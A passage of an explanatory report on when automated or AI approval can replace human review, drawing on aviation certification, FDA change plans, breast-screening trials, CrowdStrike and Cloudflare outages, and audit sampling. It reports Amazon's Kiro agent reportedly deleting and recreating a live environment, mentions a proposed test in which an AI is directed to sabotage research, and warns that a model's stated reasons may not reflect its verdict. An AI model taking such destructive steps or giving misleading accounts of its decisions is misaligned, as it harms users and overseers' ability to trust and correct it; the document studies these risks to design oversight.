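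The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Engineers rate the effect of a failure, from least to most severe, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. This rating is unrelated to whether a change is classed as major.

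The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that this rating assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the movement. Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms the fault would set off. The rating also allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the oncoming air. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out that design, because certification rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe.

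Boeing then made MCAS much more powerful. The early version worked only at high speed, could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and needed both a high angle reading and a high g-force to activate. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition. One wrong angle reading could now activate it, and it could activate again after the pilots corrected it. On the Indonesian flight, a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high triggered it more than 20 times.

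The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. In June 2020, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would rarely activate, so the FAA did not examine it closely. Boeing submitted no certification documents explaining the 2016 expansion of MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the expansion, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided what training pilots needed did not. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had found in 2019 that Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently.

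Boeing's description of the function also reduced scrutiny. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, according to a record published by a US House of Representatives committee. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing system. Meta's questionnaire has a similar weakness, because the team that wants to launch also describes what it is launching.

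People made all these errors, so the case does not support human approval over automated approval. However, software that relied on the old rating would have repeated the mistake. In code, raising the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees might mean changing a single number. EASA's exception for numbers within a verified range would not apply, because 2.5 is far outside the range in the original assessment.

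A company can guard against this by recording the assumptions behind each low-risk classification and cancelling the classification when one of them changes. Suppose the medical company classifies the memory in its permissions service as low-risk because it keeps answers for at most one second and serves only the staff canteen's menu. If an edit raised the limit to ten minutes or started using the memory for patient records, a person would have to review the whole function again, not just the edited lines, because the danger comes from how those lines interact with the rest of the service. The company should record only assumptions that could change the classification, or almost every edit will cancel it.

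### Approving future device updates in advance

Makers of AI medical devices often want to retrain their models on new data. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker can include a predetermined change control plan when it first seeks authorisation for the device. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for the industry, explains that these plans are optional and that changes that follow an authorised plan need no new submission.

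The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. The December 2024 version gives the example of a hypothetical intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes the model detects) does not fall by more than a stated margin.

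The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original model detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. The retrained model detects 1,800 of 2,000 test episodes, also 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.7% to 91.3%, so its lower end is above the 88% limit. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker can release the update without asking the FDA. The maker must still approve the update under its own quality system, and should revise the labelling and inform users. If the model had detected 360 of only 400 test episodes, the interval would start at about 87.1%, below the limit, and the update would fail.

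In the example of a change outside the plan, the maker retrains the monitor and finds that it can now also predict instability before it begins. Sensitivity and false alarms are unchanged. The maker wants to advertise the new ability, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission. An update can therefore fall outside a plan even if it makes the device more useful and no worse on any measure in the plan.

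A change listed in the plan must also be tested the way the plan specifies. In another FDA example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to use a different standard for the correct answers than the plan specified. That update also needs a new submission, because the FDA authorised the change together with its test.

Unlike Meta's Blanket AutoAccept, the FDA's approach can cover updates whose details are not yet known, because each update must pass a test specified in advance. A plan for the permissions service could allow any speed improvement that passes a test confirming that doctors lose access within one second of losing permission, but only if the plan's author thought to include that test.

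### When a tool replaces a check

An AI approver is a tool that can miss errors. Aircraft and car makers have rules for such tools, although most of the tools they use are conventional programs, such as one that searches code for possible division by zero.

In aviation, the software standard DO-178C determines when a tool needs qualification, and its companion DO-330 describes how to qualify it. A tool needs qualification if it automates, reduces or eliminates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The strictness depends on how serious a failure of the aircraft software would be and on what the tool could do wrong. Level 1 is the strictest:

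| What the tool could do wrong | Software whose failure could be catastrophic | Software whose failure would have minor effects |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Miss an error, where its result also justifies skipping other work | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work skipped | Level 5 | Level 5 |

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, bases the confidence required in a software tool on whether a fault in the tool could introduce or miss a safety error, and on how likely a later step is to prevent or detect that error. If detection is very likely, the tool needs no qualification. If it is unlikely, the tool needs the highest level of confidence, and the evidence required then depends on how dangerous the car function is. For the most dangerous functions, the standard more strongly recommends testing the tool against its requirements, or developing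 it under a safety standard, than relying on its record in earlier use.

At the medical company, an AI that only comments on changes would need little evidence of reliability if a person still read each change carefully. If the AI's approval replaced that reading, an error like the stale permission would be unlikely to be caught later, so the company would need the highest level of confidence in the AI. Having a person click "approve" afterward would not lower that requirement much if people missed most of what the AI missed, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. An AI that also rewrote the code before approving it could insert errors as well as miss them, and DO-330 treats tools that can insert errors far more strictly.

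DO-330 is relatively lenient toward checking tools, which makes sense in aviation because other reviews and tests remain in place. A software company has less reason to be lenient if its AI approver is the last effective check.

To qualify its approver, the company could list the flaws the approver must catch, plant them in realistic changes and count the misses. If the approver caught 59 randomly chosen flaws of one kind without a miss, the company could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of that kind. To show a catch rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the approver would have to catch 299 without a miss. The company would have to repeat the test when it replaced the model or used the approver on a different kind of code. This method works for defined flaws, such as leaked passwords or missing access checks. "Any harmful change" is too broad a requirement to test this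 way, so even a qualified approver could miss dangers that nobody had listed.

### One reader or two

Sweden's MASAI trial tested letting AI decide how many people read each breast scan. Two radiologists normally read each scan in Sweden. From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either this standard procedure or screening with AI support. The AI rated each scan from 1 to 10. Scans rated 10 got two human readers and the rest got one. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans in the AI group went to a single reader.

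*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detection and workload results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the number of interval cancers found during follow-up of the women. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

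| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI support reduced the number of readings by 44.2%, with no significant increase in false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to count the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The procedure met that standard, but the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

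The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, or might have grown slowly enough for the next screening to catch them in time. Earlier detection probably helped other women, because most of the additional cancers were invasive. Follow-up is still a better test of safety than detection alone.

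A human read every scan in the AI group, including those with the lowest risk scores. The readers could see the AI's score, and on higher-risk scans the AI also marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of helping people read them. It supports giving low-risk cases less human attention, but it did not test removing human readers from those cases. According to AJMC, an American healthcare journal, Gommers does not think the results support replacing radiologists, though they may justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload.

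Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI without a human reader. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 93% to 104%. Radiologists also read the same scans, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

### Clearing normal cases without a person

Regulators have allowed some medical systems to clear patients without a human reader. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes. If it finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. If not, it recommends another test in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs.

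Before authorisation, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures. An independent reading centre determined the correct answers from more detailed images. The researchers had set targets beforehand of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the system correctly clears. Among 819 people with usable results, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

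The system therefore missed about one in eight people with the disease. This can still be acceptable because the disease usually develops slowly, the next test may catch it, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination. A company with an equally accurate automated code approver could not use the same argument for changes to its permissions service, because a later check can't undo the harm from a bad change.

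ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is closer to the approval systems in software companies because it handles only the easy cases. It writes final reports for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. It received European certification in 2022, which required an independent body to assess its clinical evidence, but the full assessment is not public. Oxipit reported that the system had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under human supervision before certification. A hospital that adopts ChestLink first runs it on old X-rays, then has radiologists check its reports, and only then lets it report alone.

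Vercel's trial followed a similar sequence, but the company had a weaker way to check the answers. A radiologist can re-examine an X-ray for anything the system missed, while Vercel had only its own judgment of how risky a change was, which could not reveal a flaw nobody had noticed.

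## Limiting the harm of a wrong approval

Software companies can use later steps to limit the damage from a wrong approval, just as next year's eye test may catch a case that IDx-DR missed. In the cost rule, these steps reduce L, the loss when a harmful case gets through, without changing the approver's miss rate. The same approver may therefore be good enough for a change that reaches a hundred machines and takes a minute to undo, but not for one that reaches every machine at once.

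### Safeguards after approval

In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small group first and widens the group step by step. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, releases its program code this way, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). New code first handles the traffic of Cloudflare's own employees, then that of growing shares of customers, starting with those who use the free service. Before a release, each team must define which measurements count as failure, how the release will proceed and what to do if it fails. Software checks these measurements at every step and, if a step fails, begins a rollback to the previous version without waiting for a person.

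The failure limits are stop conditions set in advance, like those Vercel chose before its trial. A strict limit halts some harmless releases, but Cloudflare accepts such false alarms for some services.

Two other safeguards can limit damage that nobody has noticed yet. A volume limit caps how much an automated approver can let through, as Meta's daily caps on runbooks do. With a cap of 50 changes a day, a flaw that takes four days to discover can affect at most 200 changes. A permission limit restricts what a program can do. If an agent can only read a database, it can't delete the data, whatever its approver decides.

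### Releasing to 1% of machines first

Suppose a program runs on a million machines, and a faulty update would crash all of them at a cost of $10 each. Releasing the update everywhere at once would cost $10 million. If the company releases it to 1% of the machines first and a health check detects the fault, the loss is only $100,000. But the check may miss the fault. If f is the share of machines in the first stage and d is the chance that the check detects the fault before the release widens, the expected loss from a faulty update is

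L × [d × f + (1 − d)]

| Release | Chance of detection | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| All machines at once | – | $10,000,000 |
| 1% first | 95% | $595,000 |
| 0.1% first | 95% | $509,500 |
| 1% first | 99% | $199,000 |
| 1% first | 0% | $10,000,000 |

Once the first group is small, improving the health check helps more than shrinking the group further. Most of the $595,000 comes from the 5% of cases in which the check misses the fault and the update reaches everyone. A smaller group can also make faults harder to detect. If a fault crashes one machine in 5,000 each day, the chance of seeing at least one crash on the first day is about 86% with 10,000 machines but 18% with 1,000.

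These numbers can change whether a human or an automated system should approve a change. In the earlier example, a $50 human review that stopped one more harmful change in 10,000 was worthwhile only if a harmful change cost more than $500,000. If every harmful change were like this faulty update, the review would be worthwhile with an immediate release to all machines, and just about worthwhile with a staged release and a 95% check. With a 99% check, automated approval would be cheaper.

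### Harm that a health check misses

The last row of the table applies to the twelve-line permissions change. Suppose the medical company serves 1,000 hospitals and releases the change to 10 of them first. The health check shows only that the service responds faster, and the company releases the change to the other 990 a day later.

If someone notices the flaw on the first day, a rollback protects the other hospitals. Staging can reduce the number of leaks, but it can't reverse any that already happened at the first ten.

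A staged release also fails to catch harm that appears only after the last stage. Suppose an edit released over three days in January mishandles the switch to summer time. Each stage looks healthy, and in March every machine fails on the same night. Waiting longer between stages would help only if the wait lasted until the clocks changed.

A company can sometimes find a way to measure hidden harm. For example, at the first ten hospitals, a program could run the test for revoked access on a fictitious doctor and patient, and stop the release if the test failed. However, anyone who thinks of this test could also run it before approval.

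### CrowdStrike's content update

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose program, Falcon, watches customers' computers for signs of attack. In July 2024 the company was releasing Falcon's code in stages, but not the data files that tell Falcon which patterns to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company ran automated and manual tests on new versions of the code, then released them to its own staff, and then to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The data files had to pass an automated validator, and customers had no comparable control over when they received them.

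CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of data file whose definition listed 21 fields, although Falcon supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch during testing or in the first four releases because those files accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read it. On July 19 a new file required a particular value there. The validator checked the file against the definition, which allowed 21 fields, and passed it. Falcon then tried to read a value that did not exist, which crashed Windows.

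TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those already crashing. By July 29, ten days after the update, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again.

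CrowdStrike says it released the file because of the earlier tests, its trust in the validator and the success of previous releases. None of these was evidence about the 21st field. The four successful releases did not use it, and the validator relied on the same wrong definition as the file it was checking. A runbook or an AI approver with a clean record can have the same weakness if its past cases never included the condition that causes the harm.

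A staged release would probably have worked very well for CrowdStrike's faulty update, because the fault appeared quickly and was obvious. But 1% of 8 million computers is still 80,000, so CrowdStrike should have started with its own machines. The company has since begun releasing updates to a small group first, waiting before each wider release, and rolling back if a problem appears. It also lets customers choose when and where to install new data files.

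The file was configuration data and not code, as both of CrowdStrike's reports stress, but Falcon's behaviour depended on it, so a bad file could do as much damage as bad code. The company had a reason to release data faster than code, since attackers change their methods and a delay can leave customers exposed. But the July 19 file was meant to collect information on possible new techniques, so delaying it by a few hours would probably have done little harm.

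### Cloudflare's feature file

Sixteen months later, Cloudflare had a similar failure. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a website visitor is a person or a program. The model depends on a file listing the features it considers, such as traits of the visitor's request. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to every machine on the network without human approval.

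Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers changed the permissions on the database on November 18, 2025. The query then returned many features twice, and the file doubled in size. The software that handles customers' traffic had room for 200 features, far more than the about 60 it normally used. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

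CrowdStrike's validator had approved a bad file. At Cloudflare the size limit worked, but the software had no safe way to handle a file that exceeded it. The software could have rejected the file and kept using the previous one. An older version kept running but rated all visitors as likely bots, so websites that blocked bots may have turned real people away. That kind of failure is harder for a health check to detect than a crash.

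An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' traffic began to fail, but engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. They had been changing the database gradually, so the query produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database it used. This gradual change gave little protection because each file still went everywhere at once. It also made the fault harder to diagnose, because the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack.

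Cloudflare concedes in *Code Orange* that it released code in stages but not configuration changes, and calls this "a serious gap". On December 5, 2025, another instant configuration change cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The change was urgent because it was meant to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole. Cloudflare still concluded that it rarely needs to deploy a change everywhere within seconds.

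Cloudflare has since extended staged release, health checks and automatic rollback to the configuration of products that handle customer traffic. AI reviewers also check every code change against a list of engineering rules, and a change that appears to break a rule needs an additional human review. The company believes these rules would have prevented both outages, but it wrote them after learning what had gone wrong.

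If a new file is unreadable, Cloudflare's software should now keep using the last good one. If there is none, each product either lets traffic through with reduced protection or blocks it, as decided in advance. Letting visitors through unrated is sensible for a bot detector. In the permissions service, the same choice would open patient records to everyone, and reusing the last known answer would bring back the flaw in the twelve-line edit. Blocking access would keep the records private but could endanger patients, so the company may need to give doctors an emergency override and log each use.

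### Kiro and the AWS interruption

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption in Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. The *Financial Times* reported in February that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" where the service ran. The newspaper cited anonymous sources at the company and described at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

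Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that someone had misconfigured a role (the set of permissions attached to an account) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". By its account, the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

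The two accounts are compatible on the main point, since Kiro could have chosen a destructive step and the role could have permitted it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but this doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to. For limiting harm, the permissions matter more than how much each cause contributed, because a role without the right to delete a live environment would have stopped both an agent and a careless engineer.

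Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A reviewer who approves each destructive action can stop one that makes no sense, but a reviewer who approves only the access is approving in advance everything the agent later does with it. In that case, a narrow role with an expiry time would limit the damage more than the reviewer's approval.

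A second report about Amazon's approval rules remains disputed. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the *Financial Times*, described a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. An internal briefing had reportedly named such changes as one factor in a series of incidents. Amazon denied that the rule existed. In Rogelberg's (2026) *‘Proceed with caution’*, it said that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI and none involved AI-written code. Managers may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, but this is unclear from the public accounts. The episode is therefore poor evidence that a large company tried automation and then returned to human approval.

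### The Instagram account takeovers

When someone asks Instagram to reset a password, the company has to decide whether that person owns the account. A wrong approval can give a stranger the owner's private messages. Yet in March 2026, Meta listed both password resets and profile updates as tasks for its AI support assistant, which typically responded in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). In the same announcement, Meta promised that people would keep a key role in the "highest risk and most critical decisions", such as appeals by users whose accounts it had disabled and reports to law enforcement. It did not mention decisions about who owns an account.

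Meta had good reasons to automate account recovery. A thief may keep using an account while its owner waits days for a support worker. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that AI had helped raise the success rate for recovering hacked accounts by more than 30% in the United States and Canada that year. To judge the system's safety, Meta would also need to know how many strangers it let in, which the recovery rate doesn't measure.

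On June 5, 2026, Meta informed Nebraska's attorney general that unauthorised people had used an AI-assisted recovery tool to reset the passwords of Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) states that the tool "functioned as intended" but that a bug in a separate part of the code kept the system from properly verifying ownership. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were protected. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives the total as 20,225 people and says that the breach began on April 17 and that Meta discovered it on May 31. The true number may be lower, because Meta calls its Nebraska figure an upper bound that may include resets by the real owners.

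If Meta's explanation is right, the AI relied on a check that was not working, rather than misjudging anyone's identity. A support worker using the same system might have made the same mistake. Meta's error was to depend on a single check for something so important. The 737 MAX had a similar weakness, because its software could act on one faulty sensor. If Meta had classed password resets as high-stakes, it would have had reason to require a second, independent proof of ownership, whether a person or software approved the reset.

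Meta has not explained why it took more than six weeks to notice, but a likely reason is that a wrongful reset looks like good service, since the person asking gets help within seconds and doesn't complain. It causes no crash and could even raise the tool's success rate. The takeovers averaged about 450 a day, few enough to be hard to notice among the ordinary resets on a service as large as Instagram. Meta had also introduced AI help with logging in gradually, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada, but a gradual release can't limit harm that its measurements don't detect.

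The owners did notice, but they had trouble telling Meta. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that victims said they had no way to pass their problem to a human. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that security researchers publicised the flaw over a weekend. Meta says it discovered the flaw that Sunday. The timing suggests that outsiders alerted Meta, though the company has not confirmed this.

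Meta disabled the tool the same day it learned of the problem. It also cancelled unused reset links and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity again. These steps returned the accounts to their owners but could not undo any exposure of private information. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) warned users that intruders may have seen their direct messages and entered connected Facebook or Threads accounts.

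A stop condition based on owners' complaints might have ended the takeovers much sooner. If only 2% of the victims had reached someone who counted complaints, Meta would have received about nine a day, and a limit of 20 would have paused the tool within three days. A waiting period could have prevented some of the takeovers. Meta could have told the owner about each reset through the contact details already on file, and waited a day before letting it take effect. But a genuine owner would also have to wait, perhaps while a thief used the account. Meta could freeze the account during that day so that neither could use it.

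## Auditing automated approvals

Meta could probably have found the Instagram takeovers before it heard from the victims by checking a random sample of the password resets its tool had approved. If, for example, 1% of those resets had gone to strangers, a sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one takeover. Reviewers would have needed better evidence than the tool had, such as confirmation from each account's original owner.

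### How to run the audit

The medical company could audit its approvals in this way every month. At the time of each approval, it needs to record the exact version of the change, everything the approver could see, the versions of the rules and the AI model, the risk score, the verdict and the reason for it. Without the model version, auditors can't tell whether a run of mistakes began with an update. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) extends such records to cover the source data, the decision and the action's effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents. Auditors should treat the written reason with some suspicion, because a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its verdict.

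The company then picks changes at random from those the software approved. This is safer than picking every tenth change, a pattern that an author or an AI agent could learn to predict.

Experts judge each case without seeing the software's verdict. If they receive only approved cases, they know the verdict anyway, so the company should mix in some that the software refused. It should also not tell the experts what happened after release.

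The company can submit test cases with known flaws to the automated approver to measure what share it catches, with a separate block to keep them from going live. It can also slip them into the cases the experts review to measure what share the experts miss. Bodkin and colleagues describe a harsher test, proposed by Chan and colleagues, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its everyday oversight detects the sabotage.

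When something goes wrong, the company traces it back to the approval. It finds out what the approver could see and which rule or judgment let the case through, then searches for other approvals with the same fault. This won't always work. Adams and colleagues warn that blame is hard to assign when several changes go live close together, and that engineers fix some faults without anyone declaring an incident. Auditors should therefore trace ordinary repairs back to approvals too.

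Auditors have to break the results down by type of case. If the software wrongly approved 9 of 9,000 documentation edits and 41 of 1,000 configuration changes, its error rate would be 0.5% overall but 4.1% for configuration changes. In *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, Hu and Kocisak (2026) similarly warn life insurers that an acceptable average can hide large losses if the errors fall mostly on older customers with big policies.

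### How many clean cases are enough

An audit can find no failures even when some exist. If a share p of approvals are failures, the chance that n random cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

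To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 approvals are harmful, a company needs to check about 30,000 approvals and find no harmful ones. If it finds one, the upper bound on the rate of harmful approvals rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of approvals checked, so the company would need to check about 47,000 in total.

This assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they notice only a share s, the bound becomes 3/(n × s):

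| Failure rate to rule out | Auditors notice all failures | Auditors notice 50% | Auditors notice 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 220,000 |

The last column uses the catch rate of the testers who answered Claude Code's permission prompts. At that catch rate, the company would need 220,000 reviews, which would cost $11 million at $50 each. It would need only 30,000 reviews that missed nothing, which would cost $10.5 million even at $350 each. Auditors therefore need more time and better information than the approver had, which a company can provide more easily for a sample than for every change. If the auditors tend to miss the same failures as the approver, s may be close to zero for the failures the company is looking for, and a bigger sample will hardly help.

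A company can estimate s, the auditors' catch rate, by planting flaws for them to find. If they find 40 of 50, their measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 67%. A cautious company would therefore examine about 45,000 cases instead of 37,500. Even the larger sample accounts only for the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

Many companies will never have enough cases to show that harm is extremely rare. At 100 automated approvals a week, it takes almost six years to accumulate 30,000. Small audits are still good at finding widespread problems. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25% of cases would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure, and that 90 are enough if 5% would fail. Their audits test whether people understand their own work, but the same arithmetic applies to automated approvals. A modest monthly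 audit can therefore reveal that a class of approvals has gone badly wrong.

AI agents need repeated tests because they can do a task safely once and cause damage the next time. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent passed one task in all 32 runs but caused damage in 4 of them. At that rate, a set of eight runs would show no damage about a third of the time. Several other tasks had eight runs without damage, but a damage rate of up to 37% is still plausible for each.

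### Sampling by stakes

Suppose the medical company's software approves 90,000 documentation edits and 10,000 changes to the display of patient data each year. A harmful documentation edit costs $100, a harmful display change costs $50,000, and the company can afford 500 thorough audits. The table shows the highest yearly loss that would remain plausible if the audits found no failures. The loss for each type of change is 3/n times the number of changes times the cost of a failure.

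| Sampling method | Documentation audits | Display audits | Upper estimate of yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to volume | 450 | 50 | $30.1 million |
| By stakes | 50 | 450 | $3.9 million |

Sampling by stakes is better here because nearly all the possible loss comes from one small class of approvals. To estimate the overall failure rate, the auditors then have to weight each class's failure rate by its share of all approvals.

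Uniform sampling is better than sampling by stakes when the company does not know which approvals are risky. If someone has misfiled a display change as documentation, an auditor who samples by stakes is less likely to see it. The company should therefore draw part of its sample from all approvals, regardless of type.

Auditors may also want to investigate suspected weaknesses as they find them. Standard formulas are valid only if the sampling plan was fixed before auditors saw any results, so looking for more cases like the early failures can invalidate the calculation. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents methods that let auditors focus on groups of cases where a system seems weak and still draw valid conclusions. A clean result is less reassuring if auditors have to invent the cases, because invented cases may not resemble real ones.

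### Random holdouts in life insurance

Life insurers already audit automated decisions by random sampling. They traditionally required many applicants to have a medical exam and give blood or urine samples. Under accelerated underwriting, they waive these tests for people who look healthy on other evidence, such as prescription records. In a random holdout, the insurer tests a random sample of the applicants who qualify for the waiver. It then checks whether the results change each applicant's risk class, which affects the price.

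Life insurers can't just wait for deaths to reveal their mistakes. *Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) explains that most American accelerated underwriting programmes began in 2017 or 2018 and mainly cover younger, healthier people, so few policyholders had died. Software companies that wait for incidents to reveal bad approvals have much the same problem.

*2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (Klein and Li, 2023) covered 24 American insurers. On average, they held out 8% of eligible applications in 2019 and 4% in 2021, mainly because one company made a large cut. One insurer tested every tenth case below $1 million and every fifth above it. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), 59% of insurers used random holdouts. Among those that could give a figure, the holdouts covered an average of 9% of applications.

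Fifteen insurers told Klein and Li what their 2021 holdouts had found. The averages count each insurer equally:

| Result of the full tests | Share of holdouts |
|---|---|
| Better risk class than expected | 9% |
| Same class | 73% |
| Slightly worse (up to two classes) | 11% |
| Much worse | 3% |
| Undisclosed smoker | 2% |
| Insurer should have declined or postponed | 2% |

The error rate alone is a poor measure of the damage, because most of the errors were small. Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* compares holdouts with audits of medical records after the insurer has issued the policy. The audits confirmed the original risk class in 86% of cases, against 77% for holdouts, but they implied that the waivers would raise expected deaths by 15%, against 12% for holdouts. The full tests given to holdouts turn up many small differences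 in both directions, while medical records more often reveal serious illness or drug use that the applicant concealed. Applicants who have lied may also withdraw when the insurer asks for a blood sample, which removes some of the worst cases from the holdout results.

A software company can check automated approvals using both holdouts and later audits. In a holdout, it randomly picks changes that its automated reviewer is ready to approve and delays them until an expert has examined them. In a later audit, an expert examines a change after it goes live. A holdout can stop a harmful change, but it also delays harmless ones and alerts the author, who may withdraw the change or quietly fix it. Auditors should therefore judge the version the automated reviewer was about to approve, even if the author has since withdrawn or fixed it.

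Munich Re's *Random holdouts* stresses that holdouts exist to measure errors, not to protect the insurer. If a company holds out 5% of cases, it stops only about 5% of the wrong approvals. Delaying the held-out cases is worthwhile only if somebody uses the findings to improve the rules. Munich Re also advises insurers to run all the system's other checks first, then sample only from the cases it would have accepted.

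A second engineer's reading of a change may be no better than the AI's, so a full audit has to include work the approver didn't do, such as testing the change on realistic data or consulting the records department. This work serves the same purpose as a blood test, which is much stronger evidence than an application form.

Harmful changes are also much rarer than misjudged applicants. Munich Re recommends several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year. If an insurer should have turned away 2% of the applicants in its holdouts, a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them. If 1 software change in 10,000 were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would include none about 90% of the time. PartnerRe's *The Volatility Effect of Declinable Labs in Small Sample Sizes* warns that even insurers' pricing decisions can carry significant estimation risk when they are based on small samples.

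### How the boundary moves without a decision

An audit measures where the boundary between human and automated approval was when the auditors drew the sample. Software can later start approving riskier work without anyone deciding that it should.

Periods without incidents encourage companies to relax their thresholds, as Meta did with RADAR. Adams and colleagues suggest relaxing them gradually as confidence grows. But a clean record on the safest changes is not evidence that the software can judge riskier ones. Before letting it approve riskier changes, a company can have it judge them without acting on its decisions, as Vercel did, and audit that group separately.

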